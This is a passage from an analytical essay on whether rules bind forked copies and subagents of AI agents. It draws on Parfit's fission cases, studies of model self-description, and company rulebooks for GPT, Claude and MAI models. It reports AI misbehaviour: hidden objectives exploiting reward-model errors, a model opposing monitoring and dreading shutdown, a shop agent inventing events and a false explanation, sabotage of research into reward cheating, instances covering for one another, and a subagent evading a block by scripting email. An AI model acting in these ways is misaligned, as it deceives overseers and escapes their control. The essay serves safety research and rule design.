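But the theory does not show how a selfish agent could keep such a commitment. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai says that indexical values, such as caring specially about "me", are not reflectively consistent, and that the theory deals with this only by assuming that the agent has none. He is no longer sure the approach is on the right track.

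Functional decision theory also can't turn a limit of 100 units per copy into a limit of 100 units for all copies together. The copies on the cluster hold back because they lose points when they overuse it. If overuse hurt only their makers, each copy could take 100 units, obey "I use no more than 100 units" and score 100. To make the copies hold back in that case, the makers would have to give them an aim that depends on total use.

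### When forks compute different things

Vladimir Nesov has argued for regarding the agent as the algorithm and the machines as places where it runs. One reason is that an agent's policy can determine which of its instances exist. He imagines five rooms, numbered 1 to 5, for copies that all write the same whole number on a blackboard. Only rooms whose numbers are within 1 of the number written contain a copy. If the algorithm writes 3, there are copies in rooms 2, 3 and 4, and if it writes 7, every room is empty. So no copy could sensibly treat its existence as settled before deciding what to write.

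But if the agent is an algorithm, Nesov asks, which algorithm is it, and which machines are running it? Two forks with different information may still be running the same algorithm. Their shared policy could be "take 30 units if your job is small and 70 if it is large". If one fork has a small job and the other a large one, they will use 100 units in total. But if somebody retrains one fork or edits its instructions, that fork may work out its share differently, and the other fork's reasoning will then no longer determine what it does.

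Forks can also come to differ without any outside change. Nesov warns that an agent may lose control over some of its instances by thinking too much, since a fork that has reasoned for longer may reach conclusions that the others have not. An instance could try to regain that control by setting aside whatever the others don't know. More of them would share the remaining reasoning, but it might be too limited for any of them to act on. For example, after a year apart, two forks might still share the principle "take only a fair share" but not a method for calculating one.

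Suppose a fork is unsure whether the other still reasons as it does. Let *q* be the probability that the other fork will make the same choice, and assume that otherwise it will take 100 units whatever the first fork does. By the scores in the table, taking 50 has an expected score of 50*q* + 10(1 − *q*) = 10 + 40*q*, and taking 100 has a score of 20. The first fork should therefore take 50 if *q* is above 25%. The threshold is the same if the other fork would otherwise always take 50.

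The other fork would gain by falsely appearing to match, since it would score 60 while the first scored 10. A commitment held this way is therefore weakest between forks that have secretly diverged. Each fork still has its own limit of 100 units for as long as it keeps the rule, because a self-indexed rule doesn't depend on what any other machine computes.

### Promises after fission

Philosophers studied how one agent might split into two long before anyone could copy an AI system. In Derek Parfit's fission case, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, either half of a man's brain could function as well as the whole. A surgeon transplants one half into each of his two identical brothers, who have irreversible brain damage. Both wake with the man's memories, character and intentions. Parfit's article *Personal Identity* (1971) credits an earlier version of the operation to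 David Wiggins.

The man can't be both survivors, since they are two different people, and nothing about the operation favours one over the other. Parfit concludes that the man is neither. Yet almost everything people want from survival continues in both survivors. Parfit therefore argues that what matters in survival is psychological continuity and connectedness, which he calls Relation R, rather than identity.

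*Love and Fission* (Blumson and Joaquin, 2024) distinguishes four views of such cases. The last column of the table applies each view to an agent that made a promise and was then copied, assuming that a promise binds only the agent that made it or whoever that agent survives as.

| View | What happens to the agent | Whom the promise binds |
|---|---|---|
| Identity is not what matters | It survives as both copies but is identical to neither | Both |
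| Multiple occupancy | There were two agents all along, sharing one body | Both |
| No branching | It ceases to exist | Neither |
| Best candidate | It is whichever copy has the better claim, or neither if they tie | One or neither |

On the no-branching view, an agent could escape every promise by having itself copied, so the agent's makers have good reason not to let commitments depend on strict identity. The best-candidate view has the same loophole if both copies start on new machines and have equal claims to be the original.

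Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, suggests that the strength of a promise is a matter of degree, and that it may weigh less on a person whose character and memories have changed greatly since making it. Somebody might say "I, and all my later selves, shall help you", but Parfit thinks it plausible to answer that "I can only bind my present self". By this standard, a fresh copy has no excuse for breaking the original's promise, because it is as closely connected to the original as it could be, while a fork that has spent a year on other work has more of an excuse. Parfit adds that later selves might also inherit commitments, if it makes sense to think that people inherit their parents' commitments.

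His example is a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit large estates. The young man signs a document giving the land to the peasants. He can revoke it only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse even if he later asks for it. In middle age he does ask. She may feel that only the young man could release her from the promise, and that he no longer exists.

In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) replies that the example conflicts with Parfit's own rule. If one self can't bind another, the young man had no right to give away land that his later self would inherit. The wife has probably changed as much as her husband in twenty years, so her promise may have lapsed too.

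The agent in Dai's case is in the young Russian's position because it wants to promise that its copy will give up a unit so that another copy can have two. If Beck is right about what Parfit's principle implies, the agent has no authority to make that promise for the copy. But it could change itself so that the copy will *want* to choose B, which needs no promise.

Another difficulty arises if promises follow Relation R. *Fission, sameness, and survival* argues that, by Parfit's own definitions, the relation also holds between the two branches of a fork. A promise that one copy made after the fork would then bind the other to some extent, even if that other copy had never heard of it.

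### How much each copy owes

Even if both copies are bound, it is unclear how much each of them owes. Pummer (2014), in *Does Division Multiply Desert?*, raises this problem for punishment. A murderer who has since reformed is hit by a drunk driver, and surgeons put the halves of his brain into two cloned bodies, producing Lefty and Righty. The argument goes as follows:

1. If only Lefty had survived, he would deserve the murderer's full punishment, X.
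2. The existence of somebody else can't change what a person deserves, so Lefty still deserves X when Righty also survives.
3. The same is true of Righty, so the total punishment deserved is 2X.
4. But dividing a person surely can't increase the total punishment deserved.

Each premise of Pummer's argument is hard to reject in the case of punishment, so the argument threatens the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer at all. Someone could reject the argument by holding that only the murderer himself deserves punishment, but then nobody deserves any if he is neither Lefty nor Righty.

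The second premise is much easier to reject when an AI agent owed somebody 100 units before a fork, because what one copy owes can reasonably depend on whether the other has paid. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) includes a scheme of this kind. Each copy inherits its predecessor's standing commitment but not its account balance. A task creates one duty for the whole family of copies, and whichever copy performs the task is paid and discharges the duty for all.

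Gurney's simulation ran this scheme alongside two others. One treated each copy as a new supplier with its own duties, and the other treated copies as extra capacity belonging to the original owner. Sixteen planning agents and sixteen exact copies carried out 64 route-planning tasks. The technical results were identical under all three schemes, so no one could have worked out who owed what from a record of what the machines did. Every task succeeded, however, so the simulation gives no evidence about what happens when each copy leaves a shared duty to another.

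Identical copies are especially likely to have that problem because, if they reason alike, either both pay or both wait. A rule made before the fork could decide which one pays, for instance by giving the duty to the copy on the lower-numbered machine, but each copy would need to know which machine it was on.

A prohibition is easier to apply to copies than a spending limit or a debt. If the original promised not to read a file, both copies can leave the file alone. A spending limit must be divided between the copies if its purpose was to restrict the total, and a debt needs to be paid only once.

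Some promises can't survive copying in any form. Blumson and Joaquin discuss the television series *Living with Yourself*, in which a woman finds that she has two versions of her husband. If love must be constant, she must keep loving both, but if it must be exclusive, she may love only one. An agent with the rule "I am the only agent that writes to the customer database" has a similar problem. After a fork, both copies hold the rule, and it becomes false for each copy as soon as the other writes to the database.

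### Whether selfish values are incoherent

McFadzean (2025), in *Representation Invariance and Anti-Egoism*, a paper that lists ChatGPT 5.2 as co-author, argues that valuing "me" for its own sake is incoherent for an agent that understands it could have copies. Suppose there are two copies, A₁ and A₂, and a history of the world scores 1 if "I" survive and 0 otherwise. If only A₁ survives, that history scores 1 when "I" refers to A₁ and 0 when it refers to A₂. Because the same physical history gets two scores, McFadzean concludes that a coherent agent must remove "I" from its basic values, though it may still protect itself as a means to something else.

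His theorem assumes that the copies are alike in every respect that can be described without words such as "I" and "here", and that swapping them would leave all the agent's predictions unchanged. Copies on a real cluster soon stop meeting these conditions. If one is running a large job in rack 4 and the other is idle in rack 9, an agent that swapped them in its model would predict heat in the wrong rack.

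McFadzean answers several objections of this kind in *Against the Recovery of Egoism* (2025). He says location can't single out one copy, because physical laws are the same everywhere and coordinates are arbitrary. But rack 4 also differs from rack 9 in its relations to other objects, which don't depend on coordinates. He adds that a coherent agent must allow for perfect symmetry if there is any chance of it. That gives the agent a reason to have a policy for symmetrical cases, such as valuing both copies equally, but not to give up selfishness in all other cases.

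The argument also assumes that an agent's values must score histories alone. On David Lewis's account, a desire can be about which individual one is, so a selfish agent would score a history together with an individual. V(*h*, A₁) = 1 and V(*h*, A₂) = 0 then score two different situations, so they don't contradict each other. Dai's problem remains, because the agent still ranks the options differently before and after the copying.

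McFadzean's argument is even weaker against a self-indexed rule about conduct, because two indistinguishable copies can both follow "I use no more than 100 units" without deciding which of them is the real "I". The argument is stronger against "I keep myself running", because an agent that follows this rule before a fork has to decide which copy's survival would count.

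## How language models' behaviour depends on what they take themselves to be

A language model learns from its training text what AI systems are like, and it usually learns from later training or from its instructions that it is one. If it combines these two facts, a statement about AI systems in general can change its behaviour. A category-based rule can guide an agent only if the agent makes the same kind of inference. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether models make this inference, and what else changes when somebody alters a model's description of itself.

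The way language models are trained gives reason to expect self-descriptions to affect their behaviour. Developers first train a model to predict text that people wrote in many voices. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains on its Alignment Science Blog that to predict well, a model must learn *personas*, patterns in how particular characters think and behave. A line such as "You are an AI assistant" may then determine which persona the model adopts.

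### Acting on a description of a named assistant

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, fine-tuned GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. According to one description, a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German, but the training text contained no examples of it doing so. The test prompt gave Pangolin's name and a question in English, and the model passed if it replied in German.

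Training GPT-3 on 300 copies of each chatbot's description did not teach it to answer as that chatbot. When the prompt named the chatbot, GPT-3 answered as it would at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before the extra training, and Berglund and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the scoring. Using 300 paraphrases instead of copies raised the figure to 17%. In a harder test, the prompt gave only the name of the company that made the chatbot, so the model had to combine "Latent AI makes Pangolin" with "Pangolin answers in German". The best model scored 9%.

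Even the smallest models learned to recite the descriptions almost perfectly but were much worse at acting on them, so memory was not the main obstacle. A model that can quote a rule about assistants of its kind may therefore still fail to follow it.

Berglund and colleagues illustrate the missing step with a case much like Perry's supermarket. Brad Pitt, who has amnesia, reads that Brad Pitt needs a daily medicine, but he doesn't look for it until he suspects that he is Brad Pitt. They thought that models like GPT-3 had at most weak self-knowledge of this kind. Scores rose with model size, so the low scores from 2023 are weak evidence about the much larger models of 2026.

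Another of their experiments shows that a behaviour can outlast the description that led to it. They rewarded LLaMA models with up to 1 point for writing a positive film review and an extra 10 points for writing in German, which the prompt didn't mention. A model that had read about Pangolin soon found the bonus and was writing in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, while a model that hadn't read about Pangolin never found it. Afterwards, the first model tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot.

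If a model begins to obey the rule "AI systems do not do X" because it takes itself to be an AI system, and its developer then rewards it for obeying, obeying may become a habit that no longer depends on that belief. A change in how the model classifies itself would then weaken its compliance less than the rule's wording suggests.

### Showing the rest of a type's behaviour

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether a model trained on part of a described pattern would also show the rest. They first trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The documents described 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate.

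Marks and colleagues then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors. It also began to exploit the other five, which this training had not covered. It even exploited errors it had just learned about from a news article, and did so more readily than it catered to similar preferences of groups such as mathematicians. Models trained without the documents did all this much less, so reading the descriptions helped the model generalise from the 47 errors to the rest. Anthropic researchers later repeated the procedure with another model, Llama 3.3 70B, which also generalised beyond its training.

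One explanation is that the model learned to see itself as a member of a type. Evan Hubinger, who worked on the experiment, takes roughly this view in the 2025 essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He says the documents gave the model the concept of an AI that flatters reward models, and that training on some of that character's traits then brought out the others "for free".

Marks and colleagues describe the model as having an objective, which is to do whatever it believes reward models rate highly. On that account, its beliefs about *reward models* explain the five extra behaviours, and it needs no belief about what kind of AI it is. The experiments fit both this explanation and the one in which the model is playing a type of AI. Persuading the model that it is a different kind of AI might stop the behaviour if it is playing a type, but not if it has the objective.

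### Changing what a model reads about AI systems

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues give the most direct evidence on the effect of statements about AIs as a class. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) from scratch, varying what the training text said about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices and behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

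Each model then answered thousands of two-option questions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either give it the goals its developers specified or make it loyal to the AI's own values while appearing to comply. The second option counts as misaligned. The invented documents covered scenarios from the set of questions based on articles, but not from the set based on textbooks.

The table shows the share of misaligned answers. "Post-training" means the later stages of training, in which the models learned from example conversations and from pairs of better and worse answers. In the last column, the models also had an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

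| What the model read about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Reading documents about well-behaved AIs had a large effect on the model's behaviour, which extended to scenarios the documents had not covered and persisted through post-training. The prompts for the first two columns began with variations on "You are an artificial intelligence (AI)", which identified the model as a member of the class the documents described.

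Training on documents about badly behaved AIs had a less consistent effect. It raised the misaligned share only slightly, and after post-training the model trained on them did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train out of a model. When they added the same kind of documents only at the very end of the first stage of training, the share rose to 74% and was still 43% after post-training with the same instruction. Text about AI systems clearly affects a model's choices, but the direction of the effect also depends on when the model was trained on it and what training followed.

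### The effect of one sentence naming the class

Tice and colleagues also asked the post-trained models the questions with and without the sentence "You are an AI assistant". The sentence contains no instruction about how to behave, only a classification. These are the results for the textbook questions, including three models from other developers:

| Model | Without the sentence | With it |
|---|---|---|
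| Ordinary web text | 29% | 39% |
| Most text about AI removed | 25% | 26% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 10% | 10% |
| Llama-2 7B | 43% | 26% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 12% | 8% |
| OLMo-3 7B | 11% | 10% |

The model trained on ordinary web text apparently associated being an AI assistant with behaving worse. The sentence made almost no difference to the model trained on little text about AI. The Llama and OLMo models behaved better when given it, perhaps because their post-training had linked the words "AI assistant" to careful answers.

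This exposes a problem with category-based rules that is separate from whether a system belongs to the category. A rule that begins "AI systems must not" also labels the model as an AI system, which may activate everything else it has learned about them. That could strengthen or weaken the rule's effect, depending on the model. A rule that begins "You must not" avoids the label. However, Tice and colleagues tested a bare classification, not a rule. They also did not try other labels, such as "You are a shop assistant", so some of the change may come from adding any opening sentence.

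One experiment used a persona unrelated to AI assistants. The researchers wrote 28,872 stories about a virtuous character with a placeholder for a name, trained a model on them, and told the model it was that character. It gave fewer misaligned answers than the model trained on ordinary text. However, the researchers had also removed most discussion of AI from its training text, which by itself lowers the share of misaligned answers, so the stories may explain only part of the improvement.

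All these figures come from small models choosing between two written options. The invented documents also described how AIs behave rather than rules they must follow, and a model might copy how AIs usually behave without treating a rule for AIs as binding.

### Models that claim to be conscious

*Consciousness Cluster*, a 2026 paper by James Chua and colleagues, directly changed what models said about themselves. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 normally denies being conscious. Chua's team trained it on 600 short examples in which it said it was conscious and had feelings, while still identifying itself as an AI. They then tested it on 20 preferences that the examples didn't mention.

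Several of the model's expressed attitudes shifted. It sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down. It also expressed opposition to people monitoring its reasoning, a desire for lasting memory and more independence, and the view that AIs deserve moral consideration. Its expressed attitudes to adversarial testing and to having a body did not clearly change. Two other models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1, shifted in the same directions, but less.

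The team also trained comparison models to make other claims about themselves:

- **A toaster:** This model learned to say that it was running on a toaster. Chua reports no significant difference between its behaviour and the original model's, which counts against the idea that training on any strange self-description would have had the same effect.
- **Not conscious:** This model gave short answers in the same format as the 600 examples, but denied being conscious. It checks whether the format was responsible for the change.
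- **A conscious human:** This model behaved somewhat differently from the conscious AI, so the shift was probably more than an imitation of people.

A commenter on the authors' summary suggested that, because many people think conscious beings deserve moral consideration, a model that counts itself as conscious will conclude that it deserves such consideration too, and will therefore want survival and privacy. If so, the model placed itself in a class and applied to itself what it had read about that class. The authors also consider that the model may have been playing the part of a conscious AI. The changes were much larger when they only instructed an untrained GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious, which fits the role-playing explanation.

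After the training, GPT-4.1 still called itself an AI whenever it was asked, so it had no reason to think that a rule for AI systems no longer applied to it. The training may have given it a motive to resent such a rule, but that motive would be the same however the rule was worded. This experiment therefore gives little support to either wording.

A model's claims about itself can change easily. In these experiments, 600 examples or a single instruction changed what a model said it was like, and further training produced a model that said it was human. The experiments did not measure how confident the models were. But the earlier calculation for doubtful members of a class assumed that an agent had some estimate of the chance that it was an AI system, and a designer should not count on that estimate staying above the threshold when other people can write the model's instructions.

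### What the models did, as well as said

Most of the measures in *Consciousness Cluster* record what the models said they wanted, but some record actions. In one task, a simulated colleague invited the model to contribute to a proposal for analysing AI reasoning. The model sometimes added clauses to limit the surveillance, and did so openly. Chua and colleagues did not see models sabotage a task, and the models stayed helpful even with tasks they said went against their preferences.

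A model's statements are weak evidence because the model can conceal what drives it. Marks and colleagues trained their model to hide its objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams with access to the training data succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model, and did not find the objective in more than 70 hours of researchers' time.

Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026), in *When AI Says It Feels*, looked for effects on ordinary tasks. They wrote 100 questions, such as "Do you want to continue existing?", and used 90 of them to train five small models to answer in a more human way. Each model scored its own answers, and the training favoured those with higher scores. Any extra training tends to make a model somewhat worse at other things, so for comparison they trained another version of each model with the scores reversed, to answer in a less human way.

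The human-like models agreed with the user less often than the reversed, machine-like versions on questions designed to draw out agreement. They also showed less bias when the text made the right answer clear, but did worse on a test of truthful answering. A self-description can thus affect tasks unrelated to the self. However, the comparison can't show whether a gap of five points means that the human-like version improved, the machine-like version got worse, or both. The training also rewarded expressions of self-preservation directly, so the results can't show that a wish to survive follows from a claim to have feelings.

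Changing a model's view of itself may also change how it classifies others. According to *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026), safety training that discourages models from attributing minds to themselves also makes them less likely to attribute minds to animals. Altering the models' internal activity so that they claimed consciousness reversed both effects. If a model follows a rule that protects "beings with minds", a developer who meant only to change what the model says about itself could also change whom the rule protects.

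### When a more capable model picks a different persona

Hubinger's essay argues that the kind of AI a model takes as its pattern may change as it becomes more capable. He imagines that training could bring out any of four personas. Two are AIs below human level, with traits taken from fiction, and two are superintelligent AIs, with traits taken from the model's own guess at how a real one would behave. One of each pair is aligned with human aims and the other isn't. The argument then runs as follows:

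1. Even a weak model can attempt all four personas, but it will be very bad at imitating a superintelligence.
2. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores well on the training tasks, so in a weak model it favours the personas from fiction.
3. A more capable model gives a better imitation of a superintelligence, and that imitation scores higher on difficult tasks.
4. The same training therefore comes to favour the superintelligent personas, including the misaligned one, which would be better at hiding its aims.

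If a model reclassifies itself from an assistant to a superintelligent AI, text about well-behaved AI assistants may influence it less, and it might stop applying rules for "AI assistants" to itself. A rule for "AI systems" would still cover it under its new classification, since a superintelligent AI is an AI system, so the broader term is safer here.

Hubinger offers this as an argument, not an experimental result. He notes that the misaligned personas seen so far have been easy to detect, and he had earlier put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned personas at 10 to 15%. He also suggests that developers could use the mechanism by describing a type of AI with every trait they want, training a model on the traits that are easiest to check, and hoping that the others follow, as the five untrained behaviours did in the auditing experiment.

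### A shopkeeper that claimed to be human

A deployed model can also stop classifying itself as an AI system without being trained to. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Its instructions included the words "You are a digital agent".

On the afternoon of 31 March, the agent described a conversation about restocking with a woman who didn't exist. When a real employee of Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, pointed this out, the agent became annoyed. During the night it claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the cartoon Simpsons' home address. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

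Anthropic's staff objected that a language model can't wear clothes. The agent became alarmed and tried to email the company's security team many times. Then it noticed that the date was 1 April. Its notes described a meeting with security that never took place, where somebody told it that it had been made to think it was a person as an April Fool's joke. After telling staff this story, it went back to normal.

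Anthropic doesn't know what set the episode off or how the agent recovered, and describes it as a kind of role-play, so the agent may not have held a settled belief that it was human. Still, the episode weakens the case for one suggested repair to category-based rules, telling each system in its instructions that it belongs to the category. This agent's instructions included such a line, yet overnight it claimed the opposite. It did respond to the staff's correction, but it explained its recovery with a second false story.

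The published part of the agent's instructions contains no rule limited to AI systems, so this case doesn't show whether such a rule would have lapsed. The second report on Anthropic's *Project Vend*, from December 2025, describes newer models running the shop with better tools. They made other mistakes, but the report mentions no further claims to be human. One mistake concerned someone else's role. Staff persuaded the agent to announce that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive, when the vote was only meant to choose a name for the AI that managed the agent. A rule to obey the chief executive would have given Mihir authority over the shop.

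### This episode or every instance

A model that classifies itself correctly may still be unclear about how much "I" covers. Researchers have debated this for models that seek reward, the score that training gives each attempt at a task. OpenAI measures reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about what the grader prefers. In one example, a model answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number, because a stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even ones.

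A model that seeks reward might aim for it only in the current episode, or for every instance that runs on the same network. The first aim is indexical because it refers to *this* episode. One argument for expecting it is that developers will increasingly train several instances together. Suppose an instance earns reward for reporting that another one cheated. If it seeks reward for all instances, it may cover for the other and lose its own reward, so training would tend to remove the wider aim.

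Alex Meinke finds this argument plausible but thinks that another kind of training pushes the opposite way. An agent with a long task may send out subagents that are instances of itself, or have to continue from a summary when its record of the work becomes too long. In both cases, it does better if it identifies with the other instances. Meinke expects that current training contains many more of these situations than ones in which instances compete with each other.

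He also cites a model that had learned to cheat for reward and then tried to sabotage research into such cheating, so that future instances could get reward more easily. He calls this only mild evidence that a model's concern can extend beyond the current episode. The researchers had deliberately built a model that cheated, and it might have had other reasons for the sabotage.

What a model takes itself to be would affect how it reads even a perfectly worded self-indexed rule. Given the rule "You use no more than 100 units", an instance could take "you" to mean itself alone, so that each instance has its own limit, or every instance, so that all share one. The wider reading suits a limit on the total, but a model that identifies with every instance may also be willing to hide other instances' misconduct. A developer who wants a shared limit without that risk would do better to state the total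 explicitly than to encourage the model to identify with every instance.

### Comparing the two wordings

These studies show that a model's description of itself can change its answers and, in some tests, its actions. None of them tested the same rule in both wordings, so they do not show that models are more likely to keep following a rule about "this system" than one about "AI systems" when that description changes.

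A direct comparison would need a model that says it is an AI and a version trained to say it is human, such as the one in *Consciousness Cluster*. Each would do the same tasks under "You do not switch off monitoring" and under "AI systems do not switch off monitoring". The results might look like this, with invented figures for how often the model breaks the rule:

| Rule | Model says it is an AI | Model says it is human |
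|---|---|---|
| "You do not switch off monitoring" | 5% | 15% |
| "AI systems do not switch off monitoring" | 5% | 40% |

Violations rise by 10 points under the self-indexed rule and by 35 under the category-based rule. The self-indexed rule still refers to the model even if the model no longer counts itself as an AI system, so the 10-point rise would have to come from something else, such as a new motive or damage done by the training. The additional 25 points under the category-based rule would be the effect of the model no longer counting itself as an AI system. If violations rose equally under both rules, the choice of wording would have made no difference to this kind of model.

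The test would also need a version trained to make an irrelevant claim, like the toaster model, to show how much of the rise comes from extra training alone. It would have to cover rules trained into the model as well as rules in the prompt. The model that kept answering in German under other chatbots' names suggests that heavy training could make a rule equally resistant to a change of self-description whether it refers to "this system" or "AI systems".

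## Who is bound when present-day AI agents delegate work

Companies that make language models publish documents about how their models should behave, and most of the rules in these documents name a family of models. Anthropic writes rules for "Claude", OpenAI for "GPT" and Microsoft for its "MAI models". Such a name covers far fewer systems than "AI systems" does. A name in a written instruction guides a model only if the model can identify the name as its own, which it can learn in training.

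On paper, then, these are category-based rules that cover one company's products. They apply to a subagent from the same family even if no one passes them on, but not to a subagent from another company.

### OpenAI's rules for "GPT"

OpenAI's Model Spec used to call its subject "the assistant". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the version of 29 October 2026 calls it "GPT". An assistant is a role that a model can step out of. A model that manages ten other agents or grades their work might decide that it isn't acting as an assistant, but it would still be GPT.

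Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports a new note saying that GPT should not get around restrictions or prohibitions by delegating or acting indirectly. For example, if GPT may not send customer data outside the company, it may not start a subagent to send the data either. This works much like an attribution rule, since GPT can break it through another agent's actions.

The note may be narrower than full attribution, because "getting around" a restriction suggests a purpose. If GPT has a limit of 100 units and starts nine subagents to obtain more, it is evading the limit. It might not be evading the limit if it starts them because the job has ten separate parts. An attribution rule would apply whatever the motive.

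Another clause requires GPT to treat "the side effects of its actions as real", even if the task looks like a simulation or an evaluation. Starting a subagent is an action, so any damage the subagent does along the way is presumably a side effect of it. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the clause mentions only side effects, because if those are real, so are the direct effects. The omission matters for delegation because the job GPT assigns may itself cause the harm.

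OpenAI also moved the principle of controlling and reporting side effects from root level, which only the Model Spec can set, to user level, which a user can explicitly override. A user could therefore tell GPT that it need not control or report its helpers' side effects, though the change may make little practical difference if users could already give that permission.

A new section on oversight in OpenAI's Model Spec requires GPT to support correction and shutdown and to report evidence of misalignment. A GPT subagent has the same duties because it is GPT, not because the agent that started it passed them on. These requirements are also statements of intent. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

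### Anthropic's rules for "Claude"

Anthropic wrote *Claude's constitution* "with Claude as its primary audience", but in the third person. Its firmest prohibitions, the hard constraints, limit Claude's own actions and do not require Claude to prevent the same acts by others.

The January 2026 text treats copies of Claude as other agents rather than as parts of itself. Claude should not help other AIs, including its own copies, escape human oversight. When asked to evaluate a copy or a successor, it should show no special leniency. This guards against a model covering for other instances that it identifies with.

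When Claude directs other agents, it has the same role towards them that a user or business customer has towards Claude. A subagent therefore weighs Claude's instructions under its own rules. The rule for approvals is stricter. Authority can't grow as it passes down a chain of agents, so if an agent relays an approval it had no authority to give, Claude should treat the message only as a report that somebody gave the approval.

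Anthropic's approach to successor models is nearly the opposite of an inheritance rule such as Clarke's Procreation Law. If Claude helps to train a new model, it should shape that model according to its instructions and the intentions behind them, and not try to preserve its own traits. This keeps Claude from passing on flawed values by trying to preserve them. It also means that a good rule reaches the next model only if people put it there.

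Claude's constitution applies to Anthropic's mainline production models, but not necessarily to every model called Claude. It may not apply to a research model, or to a "helpful-only" model, which developers train to follow instructions without the usual refusals. A production model that delegated work to one of these could not assume that its subagent had the same rules.

### Microsoft's rules for "MAI models"

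Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its in-house models on 14 September 2026 and invited public comments on it in *Humanist AI in practice* (Microsoft AI, 2026). According to Bishop's *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (2026), the draft bars the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. Kovacs's *Microsoft AI Code of Conduct Sets Cyberattack Boundaries, Chain of Command* (2026) reports that it also covers the chain of command (whose instructions take priority) and safeguards for agents.

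Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described the code to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for the company's future models. A developer can define the class of models its code covers to include ones that don't exist yet. But the company, not the current model, must make sure the next one follows the code.

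The table sorts the main clauses by how they would apply to a subagent.

| Rule | Kind of rule | Effect when the model starts a subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude never breaks a hard constraint | Category-based, about each model's own acts | Covers the subagent if it is a mainline Claude model |
| Claude does not help its copies escape oversight | Category-based, about each model's own acts | Claude breaks it by helping, not merely because a copy misbehaves |
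| GPT does not get around restrictions by delegating | Attribution, at least for deliberate evasion | GPT breaks it; the subagent may have no such restriction |
| GPT supports correction and shutdown | Category-based | Covers the subagent if it is GPT |
| MAI models do not resist shutdown | Category-based | Covers the subagent if it is an MAI model |

None of these is an inheritance rule. A subagent from the same family usually doesn't need one, because it had the same training. But businesses and users usually address their instructions to "you", which makes them self-indexed, and a subagent doesn't learn those instructions in training.

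### What a subagent receives

An agent that divides a job and hands parts of it to subagents is often called an orchestrator. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, released a program for running teams of this kind, called magelab, whose settings show what a subagent starts with. Whoever sets up the team chooses five things for each agent:

- the model it runs on
- its role, written into its standing instructions
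- its tools, such as the ability to edit files or run programs
- which other agents it can contact
- any tasks it has at the start

The agents do not share their reasoning or conversations. One agent passes information to another only by sending a message or saving a file in a shared folder. Two agents on the same model have the same training, but neither has direct access to what a user told the other.

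For example, a user might ask an orchestrator to settle forty customer complaints and add that customer 17 is suing the company, so nobody should contact her. The orchestrator splits the complaints into four batches and writes to each subagent, "Resolve these ten complaints. You can use email." The subagent with the second batch emails customer 17. The subagent's training didn't fail, since it included nothing about customer 17, and the orchestrator sent no email.

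| Where the restriction is | Does a subagent on the same model have it? | Does a subagent on another model have it? |
|---|---|---|
| In the model's training | Yes, as far as the training worked | Only if its own developer trained it in |
| In the orchestrator's standing instructions | Only if somebody copies it | Only if somebody copies it |
| In the user's conversation with the orchestrator | Only if the orchestrator restates it | Only if the orchestrator restates it |
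| In software that blocks the action | Yes, if the block covers the subagent | Yes, if the block covers the subagent |

The orchestrator has to notice that the restriction matters for this batch before it can restate it. That can be hard if the user gave the restriction an hour earlier and the complaints identify customers by name instead of number. If the orchestrator leaves the restriction out, the subagent can't easily make up for it. According to Mowshowitz, the new Model Spec tells GPT to follow the spirit of its instructions as well as the letter, and to consider other evidence of what the person wants, but here that evidence is in a conversation the subagent never saw.

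Forwarding the user's exact words would solve this problem but could let the subagents exceed a shared limit. If the user wrote "you may refund up to $50 in total", each of the four subagents could read "you" as itself, and together they could refund $200. The orchestrator would have to limit each subagent to $12.50 or let only one issue refunds.

Blocking software avoids both difficulties, since it can stop all email to customer 17 and keep a single count of refunds. But it works only for restrictions that somebody has thought to program, and a general tool can defeat it. For example, a subagent without an email tool might still send mail by writing a short script, if it can run programs and reach the network.

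### One manager and eight programmers

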